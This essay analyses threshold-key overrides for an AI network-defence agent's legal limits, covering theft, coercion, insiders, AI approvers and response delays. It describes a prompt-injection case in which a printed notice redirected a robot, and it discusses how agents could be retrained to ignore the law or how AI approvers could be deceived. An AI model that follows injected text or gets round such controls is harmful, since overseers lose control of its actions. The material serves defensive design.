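Suppose an attacker has a probability p of gaining control of any particular key during a year, and that getting one key makes it no easier to get another. If an override needs k of n keys, the attacker's chance of getting enough of them is

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys out of n. Take a 2-of-3 threshold with p = 0.05. The attacker could get exactly two keys in three ways, with a combined probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007125, or all three keys, with a probability of 0.05³ = 0.000125. The total is 0.00725.

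The same formula gives the chance that enough keyholders are available for a justified override if p is instead the chance that a given keyholder answers and signs, which the table sets at 0.9. The table's last column adds a 1 percent chance of an event that gives the attacker every key at once.

| Rule | Attacker gets enough keys | Enough keyholders available | Attacker gets enough keys, with the 1% event |
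|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.060 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.0025 | 0.81 | 0.012 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.00725 | 0.972 | 0.017 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00116 | 0.991 | 0.011 |

All three inputs are illustrative guesses, so the comparisons between rows matter more than the figures. Requiring both of two keys makes theft 20 times less likely than with a single key, but nearly one justified override in five fails for lack of a signature. A 3-of-5 threshold makes both theft and failed overrides less likely than a single key does.

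The last column adds a 1 percent chance of a common-cause failure, an event that defeats several keyholders at once. This raises the risk for 3-of-5 to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 0.011, and shrinks its advantage over a single key from 43-fold to about fivefold. Adding more keyholders would hardly help, because the 1 percent chance would remain. The risk also accumulates. The political scientist Scott Sagan told Stanford News, in *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, that events with a low probability on any given day become likely over time. At 1.1 percent a year, an agency would have about an 11 percent chance of losing control of its override within ten years.

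Drawing keyholders from separate institutions helps more than adding keyholders from the same one. Suppose the agency, the court and the inspectorate have three keyholders each. If keyholders were compromised independently, the attacker's chance would be 0.0084 if any three of the nine could approve an override, and 0.0029 if one had to come from each institution. The larger benefit of requiring all three institutions is that a corrupt director or a break-in at the agency exposes only the agency's part. That benefit disappears if all three buy their signing devices from one supplier or log in through the same service.

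### The Ronin bridge

In March 2022 thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-linked digital currency from the Ronin bridge, which moved cryptocurrency between Ethereum and an online game's network. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. If each validator had independently had a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of an attacker controlling at least five would have been about one in 30,000.

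But the validators were not independent, because the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee and used that access to enter the company's systems and reach all four. Assuming, as before, a 5 percent chance of compromise for the company and for each of the five other validators, the chance of a theft was already about 1.1 percent, roughly 340 times the chance calculated for nine separate keys.

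The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, an organization of the game's community. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users and asked for help from the DAO, which let the company sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attackers used it three months later. Anyone who broke into Sky Mavis could get all five signatures, so requiring five made the bridge no safer than a single key would have.

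Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not make a withdrawal. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers working for North Korea.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five because some validators fell behind the others or got stuck, so a higher threshold might have blocked genuine withdrawals. After the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight. If each validator were available 90 percent of the time, that change would cut the chance of completing a genuine withdrawal from 99.9 percent to 77 percent.

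The company called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to have more than 100, but the number was only part of the problem. Even a hundred validators would be no safer if one company could sign for most of them. The original nine would have been hard to rob in this way if they had been under separate control. At Bybit, the shared weakness was a web page that all the keyholders relied on, rather than a common owner, and the theft also succeeded.

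For each pair of keyholders, an agency can check whether any single person, program or supplier could produce both signatures. The check should cover any signing authority that a keyholder has delegated. If the duty judge once let the agency's office submit signatures during a staff shortage, that permission is as dangerous as a copied key, so the agency should set an expiry date for every such arrangement.

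### When another approver makes things worse

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that extra guards could make a facility less secure, for three reasons that also apply to extra approvers.

A new guard can introduce a fault that defeats the others. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with aircraft engines. A third or fourth engine makes it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the plane. Each added guard could likewise be the one who works for the terrorists. The danger from a keyholder depends on what they can do alone. Someone who holds one share out of five can't approve an override, but can still reveal who else holds a share, when they are on duty and what evidence they usually accept.

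People also take less care when they know that others are checking. Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 people had reviewed it, apparently because switches were installed upside down. He suspects that the number of reviewers partly explains why they missed the fault. Suppose one careful approver working alone catches 80 percent of bad requests, but with two colleagues also checking, each catches only 40 percent. All three would then approve 0.6³, or about 22 percent, of the bad requests, slightly more than the 20 percent that the single approver would let through.

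Sagan's last reason is overconfidence. People who feel protected take more risks, as drivers may go faster when they wear seat belts. NATO generals made this kind of trade when they accepted code locks so that they could move nuclear weapons closer to the front. An agency that trusted its override controls might give its AI agent more passwords and connections, which would make a failure of those controls more harmful.

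Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation in which officials respond to any shortfall in security by hiring more guards, while their capacity to supervise guards stays the same. Security improved at first, then declined before it reached the target because more infiltrators got in. Shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself but left the facility more vulnerable to infiltrators. Because the model assumes much of what Sagan argued, it shows that his argument is coherent but does not show that real guard forces behave this way.

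Security scholar Matthew Bunn replied that the outcome depends on numbers nobody has. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard, which makes six guards together about 91 percent effective. Bunn added that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, and that one traitor matters much less among 20 guards than among five.

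Bunn's objection is persuasive, and it comes with a practical suggestion to measure the effect in exercises. An agency could send its approvers realistic requests with a planted flaw, such as a server address that belongs to someone else, and compare how often they catch it when two people have to sign and when four do. It could also reduce shirking by giving each approver a different question to answer. If only the judge is responsible for checking who owns the server, the judge can't assume somebody else has done it.

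### Defences against coercion

Better protection for the key does nothing against coercion, because a coercer, unlike a thief, needs the keyholder to cooperate. The usual defences either let a keyholder pretend to cooperate or make cooperation less useful to the coercer. They work very differently against a criminal than against a head of government who can replace the keyholders.

| Defence | How it works | Against a criminal | Against a head of government |
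|---|---|---|---|
| Duress code | A second PIN seems to work, but the policy gate refuses the order and raises an alarm | Good, unless the criminal holds a hostage until the break-in succeeds | Little use if the alarm goes to people the leader commands |
| Dispersed keyholders | They live and work in different places | Makes a raid or kidnapping much harder, but not threats by phone | None, because a leader can dismiss people at any distance |
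| Delay | A signed order takes effect hours later, and any keyholder can cancel it | The criminal has to control the victims for longer | Gives courts and journalists time to react, if they hear of it |
| Secret membership | Outsiders don't know who is on duty | Leaves the criminal nobody to threaten in advance | Little use, because the leader's own staff may keep the list |

An agency director threatened by a stranger over the phone could enter a duress code and appear to obey while the gate called the police. But the caller would soon see that nothing had happened to the server. If the caller could not see the real server, the gate might delay this discovery by connecting the agent to a decoy.

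The code also has to stay secret from insiders. To recognize a duress signature, the gate must store information that distinguishes it from a genuine one. Someone who can read the gate's settings may be able to tell the caller which kind of signature the director has just produced. One solution is to store that information only on a computer at the court and have the gate send every signature there.

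Dispersal and secrecy work best together. If the court chooses a judge by lot from a pool of 30 when a request arrives, a criminal can't know in advance which one to threaten. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested randomly chosen judges for a similar reason. But if the criminal has already corrupted three of the 30, each draw has a 10 percent chance of picking one of them, and ten draws have about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one. The court should therefore send a repeated or reworded request back to the judge who first refused it.

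Complete secrecy about the keyholders would be a mistake, though. If nobody outside the government knows who they are, nobody outside it will notice when a president replaces them. The government could disclose which institutions appoint the keyholders, how many there are and when one leaves, while keeping secret the name of the person on duty.

All four defences assume that the keyholder wants to refuse, but a head of government can appoint people who don't. Suppose a president has a 90 percent chance of finding or making each of five keyholders compliant. The president then has a 99.1 percent chance of meeting a 3-of-5 threshold. This equals the availability figure in the table because the calculation doesn't depend on why the keyholders sign. If an attacker's chance against each keyholder is above one half, a 3-of-5 threshold is easier to defeat than a single key.

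Requiring approval from an independent judge lowers the president's chance of getting an override much more than adding officials does. If every override also needs the signature of one judge, and the president has only a 5 percent chance of winning over that judge, the president's overall chance of getting the override can't exceed 5 percent.

A delay is also more useful for appointments than for overrides. The agency could cancel a departing keyholder's key at once, notify the legislature immediately, and make the successor wait 30 days before signing anything. A president who dismissed a reluctant official would gain nothing for a month. The wait would not slow the response to an ordinary emergency as long as enough existing keyholders remained. Mass dismissals could leave nobody able to approve an override, but that is usually safer than letting the replacements approve one.

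Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader might remove many such protections on the way to seizing power. They still expect protections to reduce the danger, because a leader acting alone could not remove some of them and because leaders may consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity. This seems right for a leader who would be tempted by an easy override but not by a month of public conflict. It is less reassuring about a leader who already controls the legislature and the courts.

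### Insiders, and the recorder at OpenAI

An insider already has some of the access an attacker needs. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan warn managers against assuming that well-liked employees are trustworthy. They cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at non-nuclear guarded facilities. The gate's administrators are the closest equivalent to guards in an override system. If they can replace the gate's public keys, they don't need any keyholder's signature.

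On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in a case that suggests what an insider threat can look like at an AI company. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company had found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The engineer had no authority to attend meetings there, which, according to the complaint, often covered confidential research, strategy and dealings with governments.

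OpenAI said that it used its own models to trace the device, fired the engineer, and had no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). In November prosecutors added that the engineer had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, since these files may not have been of the kinds OpenAI listed.

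The engineer has pleaded not guilty to the single charge, intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors point to contacts with the Saudi government, including a Saudi military employee who booked a flight for the engineer's wife and son. The defence says that the employee is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report citing The Wall Street Journal. Neither account has been tested in court yet.

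The case did not involve an override or, as far as OpenAI has said, the theft of a model. If the allegations are true, it is better evidence of how an insider might prepare for such an attack. At the network-defence agency, a recorder in the right room could pick up the duty roster, or a remark that a keyholder is short of money or resents the director. Splitting a key does not keep this information secret, so the agency has to protect its keyholders' schedules and personal details as well as their keys.

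Insiders can also collude. The probability formula assumes that each keyholder is compromised independently, but two friends who share a grievance are more likely to go rogue together. Screening them individually won't reveal the connection, as the cheating at Malmstrom suggests. Choosing keyholders from different professions, offices and career paths makes a shared grievance less likely, and choosing each pair at random makes a conspiracy harder to plan.

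Slower forms of collusion may involve no secret agreement. Suppose five officials hold keys for staggered five-year terms, any three can approve an override, and the president fills each vacancy. A president who appoints one loyalist a year controls the override by the third year. Nobody has stolen a key, and an inspector would find every signature valid. Raising the threshold to four would add only a year. Dividing the appointments among different institutions would help much more, because the president would then have to capture those institutions.

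The same drift can happen without anyone planning it. If an agency transfers approvers who refuse often and promotes those who help, it will eventually have only approvers who rarely refuse. Refreshing the key shares doesn't address this, because these keyholders received their shares properly. Comparing refusal rates over several years might reveal the problem, although the rate could also fall because requests have improved.

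### AI systems as approvers

An agency might be tempted to replace some of its human approvers with AI systems. An AI approver is available at any hour, has no family to threaten and can read a server log much faster than a judge. It can also examine every request equally thoroughly, while a tired official may not.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues conclude in *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) that splitting a task and its review between two AI agents gives less security than splitting them between two people. Multi-party authorization works because reviewers know different things and make largely unrelated mistakes, but AI agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, and the same misleading input may deceive all of them.

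Suppose each of two AI approvers accepts 5 percent of fraudulent requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.25 percent would get past both. But if each also accepted half of the fraudulent requests that the other accepted, 2.5 percent would get past both, ten times as many. Two copies of the same model would be worse, because they would make nearly all the same mistakes. Using another developer's model as the second approver should help somewhat, though developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods.

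An attacker who can obtain the approver's model, or one much like it, could also try thousands of false stories in private and submit only one that works. A human judge can be deceived too, but an attacker cannot practise on a copy of that judge. The approver's average error rate on ordinary tests may therefore be a poor guide to how it would perform against a prepared attacker.

The warning comes from expert reasoning rather than an experiment on overrides, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of them work for companies that sell AI security services. But the reasoning is sound. Gekker and colleagues also expect tired reviewers to approve requests without proper checks if AI agents send too many. This should be less of a problem for overrides than for routine permissions, as long as overrides stay rare.

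Gekker and colleagues recommend relying on human review, restrictions built into hardware, or formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Such a proof could show, for example, that the gate never opens without two valid signatures, but not that the signers had good reasons. The agency still needs people to judge those reasons, and an AI system's approval should not count towards the required number of approvals.

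### The case for having no key

The simplest way to prevent an override key from being stolen, coerced from its holders or controlled by a president is not to create one. A director threatened by a caller who mentions their daughter's school would have no key to hand over. Thieves would have no duty roster to steal, and a president would have no keyholder appointments to control. Inspectors would also have an easier job, because any working override would be proof of wrongdoing. Under an official system, they have to decide whether each override was justified.

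Justified overrides would fail too. This may be tolerable in many cases, because the network-defence agent can do most of its job within the law. It would be much harder to accept if the attacker were disabling a hospital and the agent refused to enter the one server that controlled the attack.

People in that position may not accept the refusal. Norman adds the "dedicated worker" problem to Sagan's three. When security gets in the way of the job, the most dedicated employees defeat it, for example by propping a locked door open with a wastebasket. Finishing the work on time is a certain benefit, while the security risk seems remote. Gekker and colleagues also expect organizations to bypass permission systems that take up too much of reviewers' time.

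An unofficial override for an AI agent could be an administrator's unrecorded switch for the gate that enforces its legal limits, or a second agent that staff have retrained to ignore the law. Because retraining is cheap, an agency that runs its own model can always make such an override. It would probably have one keyholder, no log and no expiry date.

As a rough calculation, suppose an official 3-of-5 override has a 1.1 percent chance a year of falling into the wrong hands, and an unofficial one has a 5 percent chance, the same as a single key. Having no official override would then be safer only if the chance that staff build an unofficial one is below about 22 percent. That figure assumes that staff with an official override would never build an unofficial one, which is too optimistic. Sky Mavis had an official way to collect signatures and still created a shortcut when it was busy. If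 an official override is too slow or too strict, an agency may end up with both kinds.

Some laws should probably have an official override and others should not. Network defenders can easily imagine a justified break-in and will face pressure to get around an absolute ban, so a well-guarded official override seems safer for laws against hacking. No emergency plausibly requires an agency's AI agents to kill an election candidate, so an override for the law against that would add danger without meeting a legitimate need. Staff asked to build one in secret would also have strong reason to recognize the request as criminal.

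Leaving out the key for such laws protects only against people who can't change the agent. Gekker and colleagues describe a possible remedy, a "secure weight module", which would store a model's weights and run the model inside one tamper-resistant device. Staff could use the model but not copy or retrain it. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop tamper resistance against the most capable states, and expect the complete device to take several years. If the agency alone controlled the keys for loading models into the device and updating its software, it could load an agent without legal limits, so those keys would need the same independent keyholders as an override.

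## What split authority costs in response speed

Staff have less reason to build an unofficial override if the official one works quickly. Most of the delay comes from people, who have to notice the request, find their signing device, read the evidence and decide. Cryptography causes almost none of it. A laptop computes an elliptic-curve signature in well under a millisecond, and FROST's two rounds of messages usually add a second or less. Equipment failures occasionally cause delays too, as when a jammed safe held up the internet's root key ceremony by four days.

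### How long it takes to collect enough signatures

Suppose the agency sends a request to n keyholders at the same time and needs k of them to sign. Their reply times are independent and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m minutes, so someone who has not yet answered is as likely to answer in the next minute as they were in the first.

While all n people are still silent, the first reply takes m/n minutes on average, because any of them could provide it. That leaves n − 1 people, so the second reply takes another m/(n − 1) minutes. Adding up the first k replies gives an expected wait of

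m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

For a 2-of-3 threshold and a mean of 10 minutes, this is 10 × (1/3 + 1/2), or 8.3 minutes.

| Rule | Expected wait, in minutes | Chance of waiting more than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 10 | 5.0% |
| 2-of-2 | 15 | 9.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 18.3 | 14.2% |
| 2-of-3 | 8.3 | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 7.8 | 0.1% |

If everyone has to sign, the agency always waits for the slowest person. A 3-of-5 threshold lets it proceed without the two slowest keyholders, so approval is faster on average than with a single director. The difference is much larger for long delays. A single director takes more than half an hour one time in 20, compared with about one time in 900 for three of five keyholders.

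The same calculation works when the signatures must come from different institutions. One official and one judge take an average of 15 minutes to sign. If three officials and three judges are on call and one from each group must sign, the average wait falls to five minutes.

The first of the three judges to open a request should take the case, and the other two should then be unable to sign it. The agency still saves time by having three people to reach, but it can't take a refused request to a more compliant judge.

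The formula covers only the time it takes to reach people. If every keyholder then needs 20 minutes to study the evidence, the 2-of-3 wait rises from 8.3 to 28.3 minutes, and no number of spare keyholders could bring it below 20. Asking people in sequence also adds time. If the judge won't look at a request until the official has signed it, the two take an hour on average, compared with 35 minutes if both start at once. Starting together also makes it harder for the judge to rely on the official's conclusion, which is the purpose of the separate checks in the EU's AI Act.

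Reply times are also correlated, because most keyholders sleep at the same hours and an intruder may disable the system that carries the requests. A 10 percent chance of a four-hour outage would add 24 minutes to the average wait under every rule in the table. The exponential assumption underestimates how long hard-to-reach people take to reply, since someone who has ignored the phone for an hour is probably asleep and unlikely to answer within ten minutes. An agency should therefore measure reply times in unannounced drills, some at 3 a.m., before it chooses a threshold.

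### How nuclear forces bought speed

Nuclear forces could not always wait for a code, so they found several ways to avoid needing one. One was to leave out the lock. For decades, American submarines carried missiles without permissive action links because radio contact with a submerged vessel is unreliable and a code might never arrive. The Navy also saw little risk that an enemy would capture the weapons, and no foreign troops had custody of them. Without the links, there was no outside barrier to a launch by a crew acting together without orders. The Navy relied on the large launch team already described, and later added a use-control system.

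The Air Force also saved time by unlocking some weapons early. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, it unlocked the PALs in their bombs before takeoff, since the crew could not do it from the cockpit. A separate coded switch on the aircraft still prevented the crew from using the bombs until an authorization code arrived. This avoided a slow step during a crisis, but it left the bombs without their innermost lock in flight. Anyone who recovered one from a bomber that had landed in the wrong place would have faced one less obstacle.

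An AI override could use this approach with less risk. Well before any attack, the agency could register the agent's key, test the signing devices and have the court's technical adviser study the network. It should not collect the official's signature in advance, because a thief would then need only the judge's signature.

Presidents also delegated the decision itself, as in the 1957 authorization that Feaver and Geers describe. Delegation removes the wait for the president, but the decision then depends heavily on the commander, who judges whether the circumstances meet the president's conditions. A general who served under Thomas Power later recalled worrying that Power "was not stable" and could, under certain conditions, launch the bomber and missile force.

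The submarines are the closest match for an AI agent that may lose contact with its keyholders, such as one on a ship whose satellite link fails. Giving that agent its own override key would copy the Navy's solution without the human crew that made it tolerable.

### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

The US military has senior officials approve autonomous weapons long before any battle. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. It needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research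 official.

This review takes no time during an attack, because the officials approve a type of weapon and not each use of it. To partly make up for the lack of case-by-case review, the directive requires the weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask its operator for further input. All the approvers serve under the same secretary of defense, so the review doesn't provide the independence that a judge would.

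The directive has two provisions for urgent cases. It exempts from senior review some weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are time-critical or meant to overwhelm a defence. A human operator must supervise these weapons, and they may target only objects, such as incoming missiles. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

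Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole, but there is little public evidence about how often officials have used it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that this could mean that no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or that any that did had received a waiver.

Congress has since made the waivers easier to count. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of each waiver within 30 days. According to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the notice must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. A legislature could require the same for AI overrides, but 30 days is far too long when an override lasts two hours. The policy gate could send the notice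 automatically when it opens.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise human judgement (Gallego, 2026). A Senate committee's draft defense bill would write the existing review into law and create a database of failures and near misses, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-2026 the January 2023 text was still the latest version, and it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's proposal.

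Pressure for speed can also change how officials apply a rule. In November 2026, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Drones had been flying over American bases, so the concern was reasonable. But if refusals go on record and hasty approvals do not, officials have a reason to approve. An agency that records how long its keyholders take should also record how many of the overrides they approved were mistakes.

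Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover the network-defence agent even if the military operated it.

### The missile-attack question

In talks before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached the courts, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a hypothetical emergency that would last only minutes. If hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them, would the company refuse to help because it prohibited using its models in autonomous weapons?

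The two sides disagree about the answer. In *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the administration, Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence.

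A Washington Post report, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), differs in some details. In it, the weapon is an intercontinental ballistic missile, and a defense official paraphrases Amodei as saying that the Pentagon could call and the two sides would work it out. Anthropic again denied it. The Post places the meeting in January 2026, whereas Albergotti puts the exchange in early December. The Pentagon's version comes from unnamed people and Anthropic's from the company itself, so readers can't reliably tell from these reports who is right.

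Still, neither side defended making a phone call during an attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it uses up some of that time. Under the assumptions in the table, two keyholders who must both agree would miss a 30-minute deadline almost one time in ten, even if they started at launch and needed no time to think.

Anthropic's account describes a narrow advance approval, much like the exemption for supervised defences in Directive 3000.09. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." The objection has some merit, because people can write exceptions only for emergencies they have foreseen. Missile defence is an easy case because everyone can foresee it and an incoming warhead is hard to mistake for something the defender should spare. Missile defence would also normally be lawful, so a law-following agent would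 need no override for it.

### When exceptions become routine

Hospitals have long made emergency exceptions to software limits. A doctor may urgently need the record of a patient not assigned to them, so many hospitals offer "break-glass" access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. The doctor gives a reason, the record opens at once, and the system logs the event for later review.

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Røstad and Edsberg examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital records system and found that staff used exceptions to the access controls too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was also too large, and the reasons staff gave too uninformative, for anyone to realistically search it for misuse.

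This evidence comes from one records system two decades ago, and heavy use doesn't show that the staff were snooping. The ordinary rules probably didn't match how they worked, with patients moving between wards and colleagues covering for one another. Hospitals also have good reason to favour opening the record, because wrongly refusing access may kill a patient, while wrongly granting it usually harms the patient's privacy. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server can do more damage, so an agency should not favour approval as heavily as hospitals do.

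The study suggests that logging is a weak restraint once exceptions become common. Reviewers could properly investigate each of ten overrides a year, but they would only skim the records of ten a day. An agency could set a monthly limit, after which further overrides would also need the legislature's inspectorate to sign. If staff kept reaching the limit for the same reason, that would be a reason to ask the legislature to change the law.

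### Four remedies for the network-defence agency

The agency can reduce the delay, or the damage that delay causes, in four ways. None suits every emergency.

| Remedy | Delay before the agent enters the server | What the agency gives up | Emergencies it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More keyholders on call | About five minutes, plus time to read the evidence | Some protection against theft and corruption | Unforeseen ones that leave at least half an hour |
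| Narrow approval in advance | Almost none | Human judgement of the particular case | Foreseeable ones that software can recognize reliably |
| One person acts, another confirms | The time one person needs | Protection against that person for a few minutes | Very fast ones in which the agent can undo its action |
| Default refusal | The agent does not enter | Whatever the break-in would have saved | Those in which lawful measures limit the harm, or a mistake would be irreversible |

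Putting more keyholders on call keeps every required approval, so it should usually be the first choice. But keeping three judges awake and available at every hour means paying about 13 judges to work 40 hours a week. Letting judges sleep at home with a phone beside them would be cheaper but slower. Adding keyholders also creates more keys to steal. If each judge's key has a 5 percent chance of compromise in a year, having three judges who can each sign for the court raises the chance that an attacker obtains the court's signature to about 14 percent, though the attacker would still need the agency's signature.

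Approval in advance is much faster, but the order has to describe an emergency that hasn't happened yet. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a version for robots controlled by language models. An operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions and objects, the area and the time window. A gate outside the model then checks every action against the mission. In one example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to station 101 when its camera picks up a printed notice redirecting deliveries to station 103. If the model tries to follow the notice, the gate blocks the detour, because text seen by the camera has no authority to change the signed destination.

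Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 attack trials with two language models. The models followed the attacker's change of mission in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary and warn that a signature can't prevent misuse of an overly broad mission. But a narrow mission can cause delays. If station 101 really has closed, the robot can't deliver the medicine until someone signs a new mission.

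The network-defence agency can't name the server in advance, because it doesn't know where the next attack will come from. It could approve entry to "any server that is erasing our records", but an intruder could then route an attack through a hospital's server to lure the agent there. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes the general conflict between approving a flexible agent's actions in advance and least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires.

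The agency could make better use of advance approval by asking its suppliers and hosting companies for permission to enter their servers during an attack. Entry with the owner's consent would probably be lawful, so the agent would need no override for those machines. This would not help if the company in the example had never dealt with the agency.

The third remedy lets the official open the gate alone, but the judge must confirm the order within a short time. Suppose the limit is 10 minutes and each judge takes 10 minutes on average to reply. A single judge would miss the deadline 37 percent of the time, and the gate would close in the middle of a justified operation. With three judges on call, the chance that none replies in time falls to 5 percent.

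An AI agent can do a lot in ten minutes, however. The Modern War Institute commentary argues that a system that completes an action before a human can intervene has in practice acted without authority. The agency should therefore allow only steps that the agent can reverse during that time, such as pausing the program on the company's server without deleting it. If no confirmation arrives, the agent would restart the program and leave the server. The gate would then have to reject further one-person orders until a judge had reviewed the first. Otherwise, a thief with the official's key could keep getting another ten minutes. Even a pause may do lasting harm if the program also controls medical equipment, and nobody may know that before the agent enters.

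For actions that can't be undone, the Modern War Institute recommends pausing first. The system waits for a fixed period and cancels the action if no authorization arrives. This default refusal with a deadline prevents an approval that arrives at dawn from opening the company's server after the attack has ended.

Refusal is easier to accept if the agency has prepared for it. Suppose the intruder erases 600 records a minute. In a 15-minute wait, the agency would lose 9,000 records if it had no other copy, but very few if it saved a copy every hour to a system the intruder couldn't reach. Better backups would reduce the harm from waiting without creating a new key to steal, though they wouldn't speed up approval. They also wouldn't help if the attacker were disabling a hospital.

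The Modern War Institute also recommends setting a system's freedom by what each action could damage, which would let the agency combine the remedies. The agent could block traffic and restore backups without asking anyone, since both are lawful. It could pause a program on one official's order if a judge confirmed within ten minutes. It would need both signatures before deleting anything on the company's server, and would stay off the server if they did not arrive in time.
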